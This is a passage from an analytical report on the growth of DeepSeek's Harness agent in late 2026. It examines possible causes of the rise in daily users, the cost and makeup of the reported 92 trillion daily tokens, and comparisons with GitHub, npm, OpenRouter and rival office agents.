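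The timing fits the desktop explanation only loosely. The seven-day average rose by 158,000 in the week after the release, but it may already have been rising that fast. About seven-eighths of the five-week gain came after October 7, when the release was no longer news. The desktop version could still have contributed to this later growth, because it permanently removed an obstacle. Someone who heard about Harness from a colleague in late October could install it in minutes. The National Day holiday may also have delayed the effect among office workers.

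### Office work and scheduled tasks

DeepSeek changed its description of Harness along with the packaging. In August, DeepSeek aimed its launch page at people who build harnesses. By early October, its product page put everyday tasks, such as organising documents and analysing spreadsheets, ahead of coding. People who do such tasks are a far larger potential audience than people who build harnesses.

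爱范儿 tested the office features by giving Harness a folder of PDFs, Word files, spreadsheets and images and asking it to read everything, check the figures, and produce an article outline and a slide presentation. Harness started two helper agents and saved the results in the same folder, where the reviewers could preview them without opening another application. They found none of these abilities astonishing, but they thought the desktop version mattered because it addressed whether people would want to use an agent every day.

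Some of this was available before the desktop release. TechNode (2026) reported on September 10 that version 0.1.5 let users upload images and PDFs and preview several kinds of files in a sidebar. But until the end of September, people had to start Harness from a terminal. If office workers accounted for much of the later growth, easier installation probably contributed more than any single new function.

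Version 0.2 also came with a plugin for scheduled tasks, which can raise the daily count without attracting new users. Someone who opens Harness once a week is counted on one day in seven. If they schedule a task to run every morning, they are counted every day, provided that DeepSeek counts unattended requests. In the 爱范儿 test, closing the desktop program did not cancel scheduled tasks.

The plugin probably had only a small effect on daily users by November. DeepSeek labels it experimental, and users have to switch it on. The example on the product page is a report every Friday at 5 p.m., which adds at most one active day per user each week. If the November figure covers only Wednesday, November 4, a Friday task would not have affected it.

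### The free credit

DeepSeek offered 6 yuan, less than one US dollar, to eligible users who signed in to the desktop version. 智东西 estimates that this was enough for roughly 122 million tokens, nearly all of them cached input, so a new user could try several tasks before paying anything. 智东西 describes the credit as available for a limited time but does not explain who was eligible. 爱范儿 says the credit was valid until October 6, but it is not entirely clear whether that was the last day to claim it or to spend it.

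Anyone who spent the credit in Harness was using the official API, so the offer was well suited to raising the count. The credit was valid on six of the seven days included in the October 7 average. It could also have raised the September figure slightly, through the last day or two of the week that figure covers.

The credit could explain a substantial part of the October increase. The seven-day average rose by 158,000 from the week before, from 271,000 daily users to 429,000, which means about 1.1 million additional days of use (7 × 158,000). If all of these fell on the six days with credit, about 184,000 extra people used Harness on each of those days. If each person used it on two days, around 550,000 people tried the offer. That is a lot for a program that had 271,000 daily users, but a free trial can attract many people who never return.

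The credit is a much weaker explanation for November, because it had run out four weeks earlier. Even if it accounted for all 158,000 additional daily users in October, and all of them still used Harness every day in November, they would make up only an eighth of the rise since September. The credit's share could be larger if many people tried Harness on a single free day and later became regular users. DeepSeek has not published how many came back.

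A renewal of the offer would change this assessment, but there is no evidence of one. Coverage of the October updates and the November user figures does not mention it. Amplifying's November 9 entry on Harness lists no included token allowance and notes only that DeepSeek plans to give tokens to plugin authors. A renewal is therefore unlikely, though a short or regional promotion could have gone unreported.

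### New models and lower prices

DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on September 10 and cut its API prices the same day. The new model replaced V4-Flash and could process images as well as text, according to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026). 量子位's *DeepSeek Harness插件一夜燃爆GitHub* (2026) reported that in August, some users had connected a separate vision model to Harness because DeepSeek's model could not read images. V4.1-Flash gave them less reason to send part of their work to another company.

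The price cut was largest for cached input, which is text that the model's servers have recently processed and can reuse. A million cached tokens had cost $0.007 at off-peak times, according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. The blog post *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price* compares this with the new price of $0.003. The cut matters for agents because they resend a lot of text. In its announcement of the model, DeepSeek (2026) wrote that charges for cached text "often account for a large share of agent costs".

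The price cut saves more on long jobs. If an agent makes 200 requests, and the first contains 10,000 tokens and each later one is 2,000 tokens longer than the last, the total input is 41.8 million tokens. Of these, 41.4 million are repeated text that the servers could take from the cache. At off-peak prices, the repeated text would have cost 29 cents before the cut and 12 cents after it. For a ten-step sales report, the saving is well under a cent.

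The price cut would thus have mattered mainly to people who ran agents for hours, and most of them were probably daily users already. Cheaper tokens might have led them to run more tasks, but that would raise total token use, not the number of users. Casual users had little to save. Uncached input also cost more than in Harness's first days. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) lists $0.15 per million tokens off-peak and $0.30 at peak times, whereas noze had recorded $0.14 for V4-Flash on August 16, just before DeepSeek raised its prices.

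The timing also weakens the price explanation. The lower prices took effect two weeks before the first counted week, so all three published counts come from after the cut. DeepSeek did not change V4.1-Flash's price when it updated the model in October. A constant price cannot by itself explain why use rose so much during the five weeks, although news of the cut could have spread slowly. The launch did get a lot of attention. Bloomberg's *China's Deepseek Unveils V4.1-Flash Model* (2026) reported that shares in two Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Z.ai, fell by more than 8%.

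The October update could better explain growth after the second count. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash-1017 on October 17 and reported higher scores on several tests of agent work, including a rise from 31.2 to 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests tasks in a terminal, and from 74.2 to 77.0 on the coding test DeepSWE v1.1. DeepSeek also said that the model finished tasks faster and with less output. People have more reason to return to an agent that fails less often, and existing users got the new model automatically if they had chosen "deepseek-flash" in their settings.

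DeepSeek had optimised this model for Harness and advised users to install version 0.2.1-rc.1 (a release candidate, published for final testing) or later. It had also optimised the model for CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy, two competing products from the Chinese company Tencent, and better results there could have kept people using them. The update may well have helped Harness grow, but the published counts are too far apart in time to show whether growth sped up after October 17.

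V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, played a smaller part in these changes. DeepSeek had planned to send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash from September 14 but kept V4-Pro available after users asked for it. Its successor, V4.1-Pro, cannot have contributed to the growth because DeepSeek's change log still did not list it in mid-November.

### Plugins

Some plugins could attract users by adding functions that Harness lacks, such as control of a web browser or memory that lasts between conversations. Others could do so by making the program more pleasant or giving people something to show their friends. Within two days of the launch, 量子位 found electronic pets, pixel whales and a collection of 18 small games. 爱范儿's *网友把DeepSeek Harness玩成了赛博乐高，我们挑出了最有意思的11个插件* (2026) described a plugin that makes Harness look like Windows XP. Pictures of such plugins spread easily on social media and advertise Harness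 for free.

The number of plugins grew before DeepSeek's published user numbers. On August 15, 量子位 counted more than 700 public GitHub repositories (folders of code) with the tag for Harness plugins. Two days later, 爱范儿 counted more than 6,000. DeepSeek reported about 35,000 third-party plugins for November 4. These counts are only roughly comparable because anyone can tag a repository, even one without a working plugin, and DeepSeek has not explained how it counted.

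If the counts are comparable, the number of plugins grew less than sixfold in the 79 days after August 17, doubling about once a month. Daily users doubled about every two weeks in the period with published counts. Developers evidently didn't need an audience of more than a million to create the first wave of plugins. Those plugins may have helped attract that audience, but publicity around DeepSeek could also have caused both the early enthusiasm among developers and the later growth.

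Version 0.2 made plugins available to a wider group. Users had previously installed them through the command line. The new plugin page let them install a package by entering its name, though they still had to know that name, and let them remove or switch off plugins. By October 21, Harness had an experimental "Discover" tab, according to 智东西's *DeepSeek Harness不可错过的12款神器！还有崔添翼推荐的* (2026). Users could add plugin lists compiled by outsiders to this tab, then browse and install from them.

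DeepSeek reported on September 29 that about 60% of users had used a third-party plugin, according to 凤凰网's report on the desktop release. In November, the company said about 60% of active users had made or installed at least one. Both figures cover the official API. The November wording is somewhat broader, because a person can install a plugin and never use it. Allowing for that difference, the share held steady while daily users grew more than fivefold.

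If the November share applies to the 1.54 million daily users, about 924,000 of them had made or installed a plugin. Even if all 271,000 September users were still active and had a plugin, more than half of the other 1.27 million users, the newcomers, would have had one too. Either the new plugin page worked well for beginners, or many newcomers were as technically confident as the early users.

The share does not show that plugins caused the growth. People who like a program often start to customise it, so frequent use may lead to plugin use. To show an effect, DeepSeek would have to compare similar new users with and without plugins and see who was still active a few weeks later.

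凤凰AI研究院's *六成用户自己造插件* (2026) is wrong to report that 60% of users had built a plugin themselves. The total number of plugins makes that unlikely. Even if each of the 35,000 had a different author and all the authors were active on November 4, they would be just over 2% of the daily users. The true share could be higher, because Harness can write a plugin from a plain-language description and many people may not share theirs. 爱范儿 made a manuscript-checking tool this way in about ten minutes. But there is no published figure for private plugins, and nothing suggests that more than 900,000 people had made one.

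### The planned marketplace and the problem of broken plugins

Plugins can also drive users away. 快科技's *DeepSeek Harness插件系统被吐槽* (2026) reported on November 7 that developers were complaining about Harness updates. An outdated plugin could stop working after an update and, at worst, prevent the whole program from starting. About 60% of active users had made or installed plugins, so a careless update could affect many users. The newest version at the time was a release candidate for 0.2.2, so updates were still frequent.

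崔添翼 (Cui Tianyi), who leads the Harness team, replied that work on compatibility was under way and pointed to a future official marketplace. TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026) describes it as a place where developers can distribute plugins and users can find them. DeepSeek could also use it to test plugins against new versions of Harness in one place. The existing marketplaces belong to outsiders, who can help users find and update plugins but do not control changes to Harness.

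DeepSeek announced the marketplace on September 29, but it was still only a plan when Amplifying checked on November 9. The support programme for plugin authors was also still a plan, and DeepSeek had not published the rules or said how much support it would give.

Neither 凤凰网 nor the later coverage describes a finished version of the promised security measures, which matter because plugins run code on the user's own computer. None of these projects was complete by November 4, so they could have driven growth up to that date only by encouraging developers who expected them.

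### Why the causes cannot be separated

DeepSeek made four changes on September 29 that may have contributed to the growth: it released the desktop version, introduced account sign-in to the general public, began giving away credit and added the plugin page. Only two user counts have been published for later dates, and even a large, sudden increase on September 30 would not show which change caused it.

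The causes also depended on one another. For example, a shop assistant might install Harness because there is now a desktop version, try it because the first tasks are free, and keep using it because a plugin turns her notes into price lists. If any one of these had been missing, DeepSeek might not have counted her in November. Because her use can't be divided among the three causes, it would be a mistake to assign each cause a separate share of the 1.27 million additional daily users.

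DeepSeek could still find out a good deal from records that it probably has:

- Daily counts from August to November would show whether growth was already rapid before the desktop version, dropped when the credit ended on October 6 or accelerated after the new model of October 17.
- A breakdown by version would show how many users came through the desktop program. It should separate new users from people who had moved over from the browser version.
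- The number of people who claimed the credit, and the share of them who were still active after it had run out, would show whether the offer produced lasting use.
- Figures for other programs on the official API would help isolate the effect of the models. If a better or cheaper model was the main reason for the growth, use of rival agents with the same model should have grown as well.

The desktop version was available for Windows and for Macs with Apple processors, but Linux users still had to start Harness from a terminal. They could use the same models at the same prices, and many of the same plugins. If the number of Linux users grew about as fast as the number on Windows and Mac, the desktop version was probably not the main cause of the growth. If it barely rose, the case that the desktop version drove the growth would be much stronger, although Linux users are more often programmers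 and could have been quicker to try Harness in August, leaving fewer to join later.

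## What 92 trillion tokens a day means

According to DoNews, DeepSeek reported that Harness's 1.54 million daily users used a total of about 92 trillion tokens a day. That averages about 60 million tokens per user per day, or roughly 45 million English words. Nobody could type or read that much, so almost all of it is probably text that Harness sent to the model repeatedly. At DeepSeek's prices, the average user's daily tokens cost about 3 yuan, less than half a US dollar.

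Zhang did the same division for the Global Times but left out the words "per user", so the article seems to give 60 million tokens as the total for all users. The average is also inexact, because it is unclear whether DeepSeek's figures describe a week or a single day. If the user count is a weekly average but the token total is for one day, there were nearly 1.8 million users that day and the average falls to about 52 million tokens per user. If the reverse is true, the average rises to about 69 million.

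### How an agent reaches 60 million tokens

Suppose a programmer asks Harness to find and fix a bug in a large program. The first request to the model contains 20,000 tokens of standing instructions, tool descriptions and the programmer's message. Each step then adds 2,000 tokens to the history that Harness resends.

| Request | Total input | Repeated text | New text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
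| 2 | 22,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 118,000 | 116,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 218,000 | 216,000 | 2,000 |
| All 100 together | 11,900,000 | 11,682,000 | 218,000 |

The total is 100 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 99) = 11.9 million input tokens, of which only 218,000, or less than 2%, are new. Five such sessions come to 59.5 million tokens, almost exactly the reported average. About 1.1 million of those are new, and the programmer wrote very few of them. Most would be program files, error messages and the model's own replies.

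If each reply is 500 tokens long, the model could handle the 500 requests in five sessions of 100 steps in about half an hour, plus the time the tools need to run. This estimate uses a September measurement by the testing company Artificial Analysis, cited by Yotta Labs, in which V4.1-Flash took 1.17 seconds to start replying and then produced 214 tokens a second.

The same token total can also represent different amounts of work, because the repeated text grows much faster than the new text as a session gets longer. The table uses the same starting length of 20,000 tokens and the same 2,000 tokens per step.

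| Steps per session | Input per session | Sessions needed for 60 million tokens | New text in those sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 290,000 | about 207 | 7.9 million |
| 100 | 11.9 million | about 5 | 1.1 million |
| 236 | 60.2 million | 1 | 490,000 |

A single long session can therefore use as many tokens as 200 short ones, with a sixteenth of the new text.

### Why repeated text takes less computing

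Before a model replies, it calculates a set of intermediate results for each token of the input. DeepSeek's servers store these results and load them again when a later request starts with the same text. DeepSeek bills this repeated text as cached input. According to Yotta Labs, the stored results for V4.1-Flash take up 890 bytes per token, so the 218,000-token history at the end of the example takes up about 194 megabytes.

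The servers can reuse only the beginning of a request, not a matching passage in the middle (DeepSeek, 2024). In an example from DeepSeek's caching guide, a first request consists of parts A and B. If the second is A, B and C, the servers can reuse A and B. If it is A and C, they can't reuse anything yet, though they store A separately for later requests.

This rule suits Harness because Harness only adds to the end of its session record. But a badly designed plugin could undo the advantage. For example, if it put the current time at the top of every request, the beginning would change each time and the servers would have to process the whole history again at each step.

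凤凰AI研究院 treats the 60 million tokens per user as the first evidence that agents are pushing demand for computing power to a new level. Agents need far more computing than a chatbot that answers one question, but the token total greatly exaggerates the difference, because the servers in the example calculate fewer than 2% of the input tokens from scratch. Separate totals for uncached input and output would be a better measure of demand for computing power. DeepSeek must have them, because it charges a different price for each, but it published only the overall total.

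### What the tokens cost

The best available guide to the mix of tokens is an estimate of what the free credit DeepSeek gave to desktop users would buy. 智东西 reported that 6 yuan would buy about 120 million cached input tokens, 1.48 million uncached ones and 0.52 million output tokens. The estimate uses the actual proportions in typical agent tasks. It very probably comes from DeepSeek, which is best placed to know them.

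The prices behind it are those that TechNode (2026) reported on September 10, when V4.1-Flash came out.

| Type of token | Amount | Share of tokens | Off-peak price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 120 million | 98.4% | 0.02 yuan | 2.40 yuan |
| Uncached input | 1.48 million | 1.2% | 1 yuan | 1.48 yuan |
| Output | 0.52 million | 0.4% | 4 yuan | 2.08 yuan |
| Total | 122 million | 100% | – | 5.96 yuan |

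Output makes up less than half a percent of the tokens but more than a third of the cost. Cached input is so cheap that 120 million tokens of it cost only slightly more than half a million tokens of output.

The average user's 60 million tokens are slightly less than half of this bundle and would cost about 2.9 yuan a day. The bill for all users would be about 4.5 million yuan a day, or roughly $670,000.

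As far as the published record shows, these prices still applied in early November. The next change came on November 18, after the user count, when DeepSeek stopped charging for web searches and page retrieval on its servers, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek API 定价调整* (2026). It now bills only for tokens. The estimate leaves out what some users would still have paid for searches on November 4.

The estimate also assumes that everyone used the cheaper model, V4.1-Flash, at off-peak hours. V4-Pro costs about five times as much for the same mix of tokens. Prices double at peak hours, which DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC from Monday to Friday. In China, that is 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m., most of the office day. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the total at 92 trillion tokens.

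| Assumption | Average user, per day | All users, per day |
|---|---|---|
| V4.1-Flash, all off-peak, 98.4% cached | 2.9 yuan | 4.5 million yuan |
| Use spread evenly over a weekday | 3.8 yuan | 5.8 million yuan |
| Half of the tokens at peak hours | 4.4 yuan | 6.7 million yuan |
| All tokens at peak hours | 5.8 yuan | 9.0 million yuan |
| A tenth of the tokens on V4-Pro | 4.1 yuan | 6.4 million yuan |
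| All tokens on V4-Pro | 15.2 yuan | 23.4 million yuan |
| 95% cached | 4.9 yuan | 7.5 million yuan |
| 90% cached | 7.8 yuan | 12.0 million yuan |

Of the changes that seem realistic, a change in the cached share matters most. A drop from 98.4% to 90% increases the uncached input about eightfold, and each uncached token costs 50 times as much as a cached one. The 100-step example session costs about 0.65 yuan off-peak if each reply is 500 tokens long. If the servers fail to reuse the cached text for just the last request, the cost rises by about a third.

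The bill at list prices was probably above 4.5 million yuan a day, because some people certainly work during Chinese office hours and some probably choose V4-Pro. Only a higher cached share or shorter replies would lower the figure, and the cached share has little room to rise. Users could still have paid less, because DeepSeek deducts charges from any credit it has granted before using the money a customer has paid in.

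### Comparison with DeepSeek's revenue

Reports on DeepSeek's revenue use two measures. Revenue to date is what the company has earned since the start of the year. Annualised revenue is what it earned in a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a full year. A company that earned $10 million last month has an annualised revenue of $120 million, even if it earned nothing before that.

The original reports all come from the American technology publication The Information, which relied on unnamed people who knew the company's finances.

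| Date of report | Measure | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| July 14, 2026 | Annualised revenue | between $400 million and nearly $500 million |
| August 25, 2026 | Revenue from January to July | about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) |
| September 2026 | Annualised revenue | $1 billion |

The August figure comes from The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. The September figure comes from The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. It had more than doubled within a few months because of a recent price rise and the models' continued popularity. Sina's *The Information：DeepSeek年化收入10亿美元，增长一倍以上* (2026) adds that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave investors the number at a meeting. The News International's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek hits $1 billion annualized revenue run rate*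 (2026) also links it to higher API prices.

If Harness users consumed 4.5 million yuan of tokens every day for a year, the total would be about 1.6 billion yuan ($244 million), roughly a quarter of the $1 billion. The 4.5 million yuan a day is about twice what the whole company earned on an average day from January to July (475 million yuan ÷ 212 days ≈ 2.2 million yuan).

But the one-quarter figure is not Harness's share of DeepSeek's revenue, because the two amounts it compares come from different months. At the end of September, Harness had only 271,000 daily users. If each of them used as many tokens as a November user, their use would have been worth about $43 million a year, or 4% of the annualised total. DeepSeek's revenue has probably changed since then. Some of the later Harness spending may also have replaced other spending on DeepSeek, since a programmer who switches to Harness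 from a rival agent may already have been paying DeepSeek for the same model.

The annualised figures may themselves be unreliable. At $400 million a year, DeepSeek would have earned about $33 million a month. Two months at that level would account for $67 million of the $70.7 million The Information reported for January to July, leaving less than $4 million for the other five months. This is possible, because DeepSeek released V4 only in April and sales may have taken off late. But the annualised figure may instead have come from a few unusually good weeks, or included money customers had paid in but not yet spent. The $1 billion figure could have similar weaknesses, and Liang gave it to investors while DeepSeek was raising money from them.

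The 92 trillion tokens almost certainly include cached input, although DeepSeek has not said whether they do. If they did not, they would all be uncached input or output, and would bring in at least 92 million yuan a day at off-peak V4.1-Flash prices. That is about $5 billion a year from Harness alone, five times the whole company's reported annualised revenue in September.

### Why the average user may not be typical

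A mean doesn't describe a typical user well when a few people use far more tokens than everyone else, which is very likely with agents. A person who asks for one short report may need 290,000 tokens. A company that runs agents around the clock can use billions.

For example, suppose a tenth of the 1.54 million users used 500 million tokens each per day. They would account for 77 trillion of the 92 trillion tokens, at a cost of about 24 yuan per user. The other nine-tenths would share the remaining 15 trillion, averaging about 11 million tokens each at a cost of half a yuan. The mean would still be 60 million, but hardly anybody would use close to that amount.

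The heaviest users may not be single people, either, since a company or a reseller may count as one user. The median, the amount that half of all users stay below, would be a much better measure of ordinary use, but DeepSeek has not published it.

The average also can't show a trend, because DeepSeek gave no comparable token totals for September or October. Tian Feng, president of the Fast Think Institute, told Zhang that the consumption per user suggests AI is moving from answering single questions to carrying out long tasks on its own. The November figure fits heavy use of agents, but DeepSeek would need to publish at least one earlier figure to show a shift toward them. Use per user could have fallen while the number of users grew.

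### Token use, useful work and profit

An agent uses tokens whether or not it succeeds. If the agent in the 100-step example gets stuck at the end and tries the same faulty repair 20 more times, it uses another 4.8 million input tokens, increasing the session's total by 40%. Late steps waste the most tokens because each step resends the history, which is longest by then.

Token use per user can fall when the model improves. If the October model needs fewer steps than its predecessor, for example, it will finish the same work sooner and with fewer tokens. A rise in tokens per user could mean that people trust Harness with bigger jobs, or that it needs more attempts to finish the same jobs as before. Figures on completed tasks, or on how often users keep the result, would help distinguish between these explanations.

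A large token total also doesn't show that Harness makes money. The 4.5 million yuan is an estimate of what DeepSeek charges, and the company has to pay for chips, electricity, staff and the training of new models out of its revenue. When it launched V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek wrote that the model's smaller stored results significantly reduce the cost of caching and that it was passing the savings on to customers. Lower costs don't necessarily mean higher profits, then. Tian, who was otherwise enthusiastic about the numbers, cautioned that such indicators cannot replace profitability. The Information reported in August that DeepSeek was still making a net loss, even though its revenue for the first seven months of 2026 was about ten times its revenue for all of 2025.

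## How the figures compare with outside evidence and rival products

Outside evidence makes DeepSeek's figures plausible but cannot confirm them, because no outside source counts Harness's daily users. GitHub stars measure interest among developers, npm downloads measure installations, and OpenRouter traffic measures demand for DeepSeek's models. Tencent's rival product WorkBuddy probably has more daily users than Harness, but the available figures are too inconsistent to rank the rival products exactly.

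### GitHub stars

A GitHub star is a bookmark that anyone with a free account can add to a project with one click. Harness had more than 33,000 stars within hours of its launch, according to i-SCOOP. The total reached 206,307 after 18 days, according to *DeepSeek Harness is still accelerating, but the shine is wearing off*, a news item from the data and AI training company Enterprise DNA. Amplifying lists 277,376 in its November profile.

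Harness gained about 11,000 stars a day in August but about 1,000 a day over the next ten weeks. Roughly three-quarters of the stars came in the first 18 days, four weeks before the desktop release. Most of the known growth in daily users came in October, when Harness was probably gaining far fewer stars.

These trends are compatible. A developer who starred Harness in August may never have installed it, and an office worker who downloaded the desktop version in October had no reason to visit GitHub. The stars show that a very large number of developers knew about Harness from the start, which makes it somewhat more likely that use was already substantial in August, but they don't show how many people ran it.

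### Downloads from npm

The terminal command that starts Harness downloads the program from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Amplifying recorded 826,548 downloads in the week from November 2 to 8.

The weekly download total can overstate or understate the number of users. Companies often use automated systems that reinstall software each time they test a change, and 1,000 such systems could produce the whole total by each downloading Harness 118 times a day. Someone who installed Harness in September and has used it daily since may not be counted in November. The total also leaves out the desktop installer and copies from mirrors, duplicate registries that many developers in China use because they are faster.

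Among the agents Amplifying tracks, Harness has 15.7% of the GitHub stars but only 1.4% of the npm downloads. Many people may have starred it without using it. The desktop version could also explain part of the gap, since its users don't need npm.

Weekly npm download counts from before and after September 29 would be more useful than a single total. Rising downloads before that date would show that growth had begun without the desktop version. A fall afterwards might mean that existing users were switching to the installer. Amplifying gives the same number for the latest week, the peak week and the four-week average, so it evidently had only one week of data. But npm publishes daily download counts for public packages, so outsiders could reconstruct the weekly series.

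### Demand for the model on OpenRouter

OpenRouter gives developers access to models from dozens of companies through a single API. Its *LLM Rankings* order models by the number of tokens they process through the service.

DeepSeek cannot easily count the people who use V4.1-Flash through OpenRouter, as with other resellers, because their requests go to independent hosts or normally arrive under OpenRouter's account. OpenRouter's figures also leave out people who connect directly to the official API. They can therefore show whether demand for the model was rising elsewhere, but they can't verify the 1.54 million.

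The table shows weekly traffic in trillions of tokens. Values marked "about" are calculated from growth rates reported for the following week. The last column combines V4.1-Flash with its October update, V4.1-Flash-1017.

| Week ending | All models on OpenRouter | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Both V4.1-Flash versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 4 | about 166 | – | about 25.6 |
| October 11 | 172 | – | 41.0 |
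| October 18 | 164 | 3.7 | 36.5 |
| October 25 | about 188 | 33.6 | 51.6 |
| November 1 | 194 | 48.1 | 63.0 |
| November 8 | 210 | 56.0 | about 73.6 |
| November 15 | 211 | 59.2 | 74.7 |
| November 29 | 252 | 100.0 | 113.5 |

Combined token use of the two versions on OpenRouter grew 2.9-fold between the weeks ending October 4 and November 8, while OpenRouter's total traffic grew by about 27%. Harness's daily users grew 5.7-fold over nearly the same period. Growth in tokens and growth in users are only loosely comparable, but demand for the model was clearly also rising outside the official API.

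*Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that V4.1-Flash's traffic on OpenRouter rose by 60% in the week from October 5 to 11. The desktop release could have had little direct effect on this increase, because Harness accounts for only about 1% of OpenRouter traffic. Some of the people who came to Harness in October may therefore have come for the model. The end of China's National Day holiday could also have raised both Harness's daily users and the model's traffic.

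V4.1-Flash-1017's weekly usage rose 67% in two weeks, from 33.6 trillion tokens in the week ending October 25, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), to the 56 trillion that Zhang gives for November 2 to 8. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化* attributes much of this rise to users moving from the old version, so the new version's growth is misleading on its own. Together, the two versions grew by about 43%.

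Growth was not steady, either. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨164万亿近期首次回落，DeepSeek宕机与上新同步上演* reports that DeepSeek's chat service and the API for its two main models failed for almost five hours on October 15. OpenRouter traffic for both versions of V4.1-Flash fell 11% that week, but the outage lasted only 3% of the week, so it alone probably doesn't explain the drop. DeepSeek refunded everything users had spent from October 8 to 14, which could have encouraged some of them to keep using Harness later in the month, although the refund was not offered to new users.

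Demand continued to rise after DeepSeek's last user count. V4.1-Flash-1017 reached 100 trillion tokens in the week from November 23 to 29, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017周调用量100万亿Token，连续六周居首* (2026). The article is a machine-written summary, but its total of 252 trillion for all models is close to the 250 trillion in OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). The sources differ more on the week of November 9, for which OpenRouter's report gives 182 trillion and DoNews gives 211 trillion. The weekly totals are therefore better for showing broad trends than small changes.

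### How much Harness is used through OpenRouter

OpenRouter also ranks applications by token use, though its *App & Agent Rankings* include only public applications that opt into tracking. Harness was eighth in the week ending November 15, with 2.35 trillion tokens, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜|“面包块”揭晓真身，小米MiMo重返前十*. At the reported rate of 92 trillion tokens a day, Harness would use 644 trillion a week on the official API, more than 270 times the OpenRouter figure.

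If Harness users on OpenRouter averaged 60 million tokens a day, like those on the official API, there would be only about 5,600 of them. This estimate is one of the few clues to how many people DeepSeek's count misses. It suggests that leaving out OpenRouter users made little difference, but it doesn't cover people who use Harness with other services or with a model on their own computer.

Harness rose from ninth in the OpenRouter ranking in the week ending October 18 to fifth a week later, but was eighth in the weeks ending November 1 and 15. This uneven record doesn't contradict DeepSeek's user figures, because the desktop version steers new users to the official API, so they would rarely appear on OpenRouter.

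### Whether 92 trillion tokens a day is plausible

OpenRouter handled an average of 30 trillion tokens a day from November 2 to 8. Harness's reported daily total is about three times that, although it comes from one program and one company's API. Harness's total is also almost nine times the daily OpenRouter traffic of the two V4.1-Flash versions.

A similar gap appeared earlier with V4 Flash. TechNode reported that on August 1 the model processed 8 trillion tokens on OpenCode, a rival coding agent, including 5 trillion from free trials. On OpenRouter, it processed 7.22 trillion in the whole week of July 27 to August 2. The OpenCode total was nearly eight times the model's daily average on OpenRouter, so a single popular agent can use far more tokens than OpenRouter handles for the same model.

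Outside measurements also make the daily average of 60 million tokens per user look possible. i-SCOOP describes a test in which Harness used about 20 million tokens in 35 minutes to build a program that tracks the International Space Station on a 3D globe. Three such projects would reach the daily average. Testers also saw 95 to 100% of input come from the cache, in line with the 98.4% cached share used in the earlier cost estimate.

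OpenRouter found that the average request from an agent carried 86,200 tokens in October. At that size, 60 million tokens would take about 700 requests, or about an hour and 40 minutes at the median gap of 8.5 seconds between agents' requests. That much use is plausible for a programmer but high for most other people, which again suggests that a minority of very heavy users raises the average.

Some of the total may be waste. At the end of August, Enterprise DNA passed on developers' reports that Harness used around ten times as many tokens as comparable programs and had a bug that duplicated the text it sent to the model. If these problems persisted into November, Harness's 92 trillion tokens would represent less useful work than the same number in a rival product.

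### Daily, weekly and monthly users

Daily users are the people who use a product on a given day. Weekly and monthly users are those who use it at least once in a week or month. Someone who opens a program every day in a month counts as one monthly user, just like someone who opens it once.

Consider a program with 30 users in a 30-day month. Ten use it every day and the other 20 use it once each. It has 30 monthly users, but an average of only 10.7 daily users, because there are 320 days of use to spread over 30 days. The daily-to-monthly ratio is 36%. In general:

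Average daily users ÷ monthly users = average days of use per person ÷ days in the month

The ratio of daily to monthly users can't be lower than about 3% in a full month, since every monthly user is active on at least one day, and it reaches 100% if they all use the product every day. Harness's 1.54 million daily users would correspond to 30.8 million monthly users at a ratio of 5%, or 3.9 million at 40%.

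Fast growth makes it harder to convert between daily and monthly users. If Harness grew at a steady percentage rate after October 7, it averaged about 870,000 daily users over the four weeks to November 4, well below the final 1.54 million. A monthly count for that period would also reflect the earlier, smaller numbers.

### Rival products

QuestMobile, a Chinese market-research company, publishes monthly user estimates for several agents for office work. Zhang gives its September figures for products from Tencent, Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance. The October figures come from 界面's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026). The table converts these monthly figures into daily users at three possible daily-to-monthly ratios. It also shows how many days a month each product's average user would have to be active for the product to match Harness's 1.54 million daily users.

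| Product and month | Monthly users | Daily users at 5% | Daily users at 15% | Daily users at 40% | Days of use needed to match Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent WorkBuddy, September | 32.4 million | 1.6 million | 4.9 million | 12.9 million | 1.4 |
| Baidu Dazi, September | 9.8 million | 0.5 million | 1.5 million | 3.9 million | 4.7 |
| Alibaba Qwen Office, September | 7.9 million | 0.4 million | 1.2 million | 3.2 million | 5.8 |
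| ByteDance Doubao Work, September | 2.0 million | 0.1 million | 0.3 million | 0.8 million | 22.5 |
| Alibaba Qwen Office, October | 46.7 million | 2.3 million | 7.0 million | 18.7 million | 1.0 |
| Tencent WorkBuddy, October | 36.7 million | 1.8 million | 5.5 million | 14.7 million | 1.3 |
| ByteDance Doubao Work, October | 19.3 million | 1.0 million | 2.9 million | 7.7 million | 2.5 |

Figures on how often people use these products narrow the range. In *AI应用月报*, 杜, 罗 and 任 (2026) published an estimate from another research company, Xsignal, that the average WorkBuddy user used the product 19.5 times in August. WorkBuddy could have had no more daily users than Harness only if its users did nearly all of this in one or two days of the month, so it probably had more daily users.

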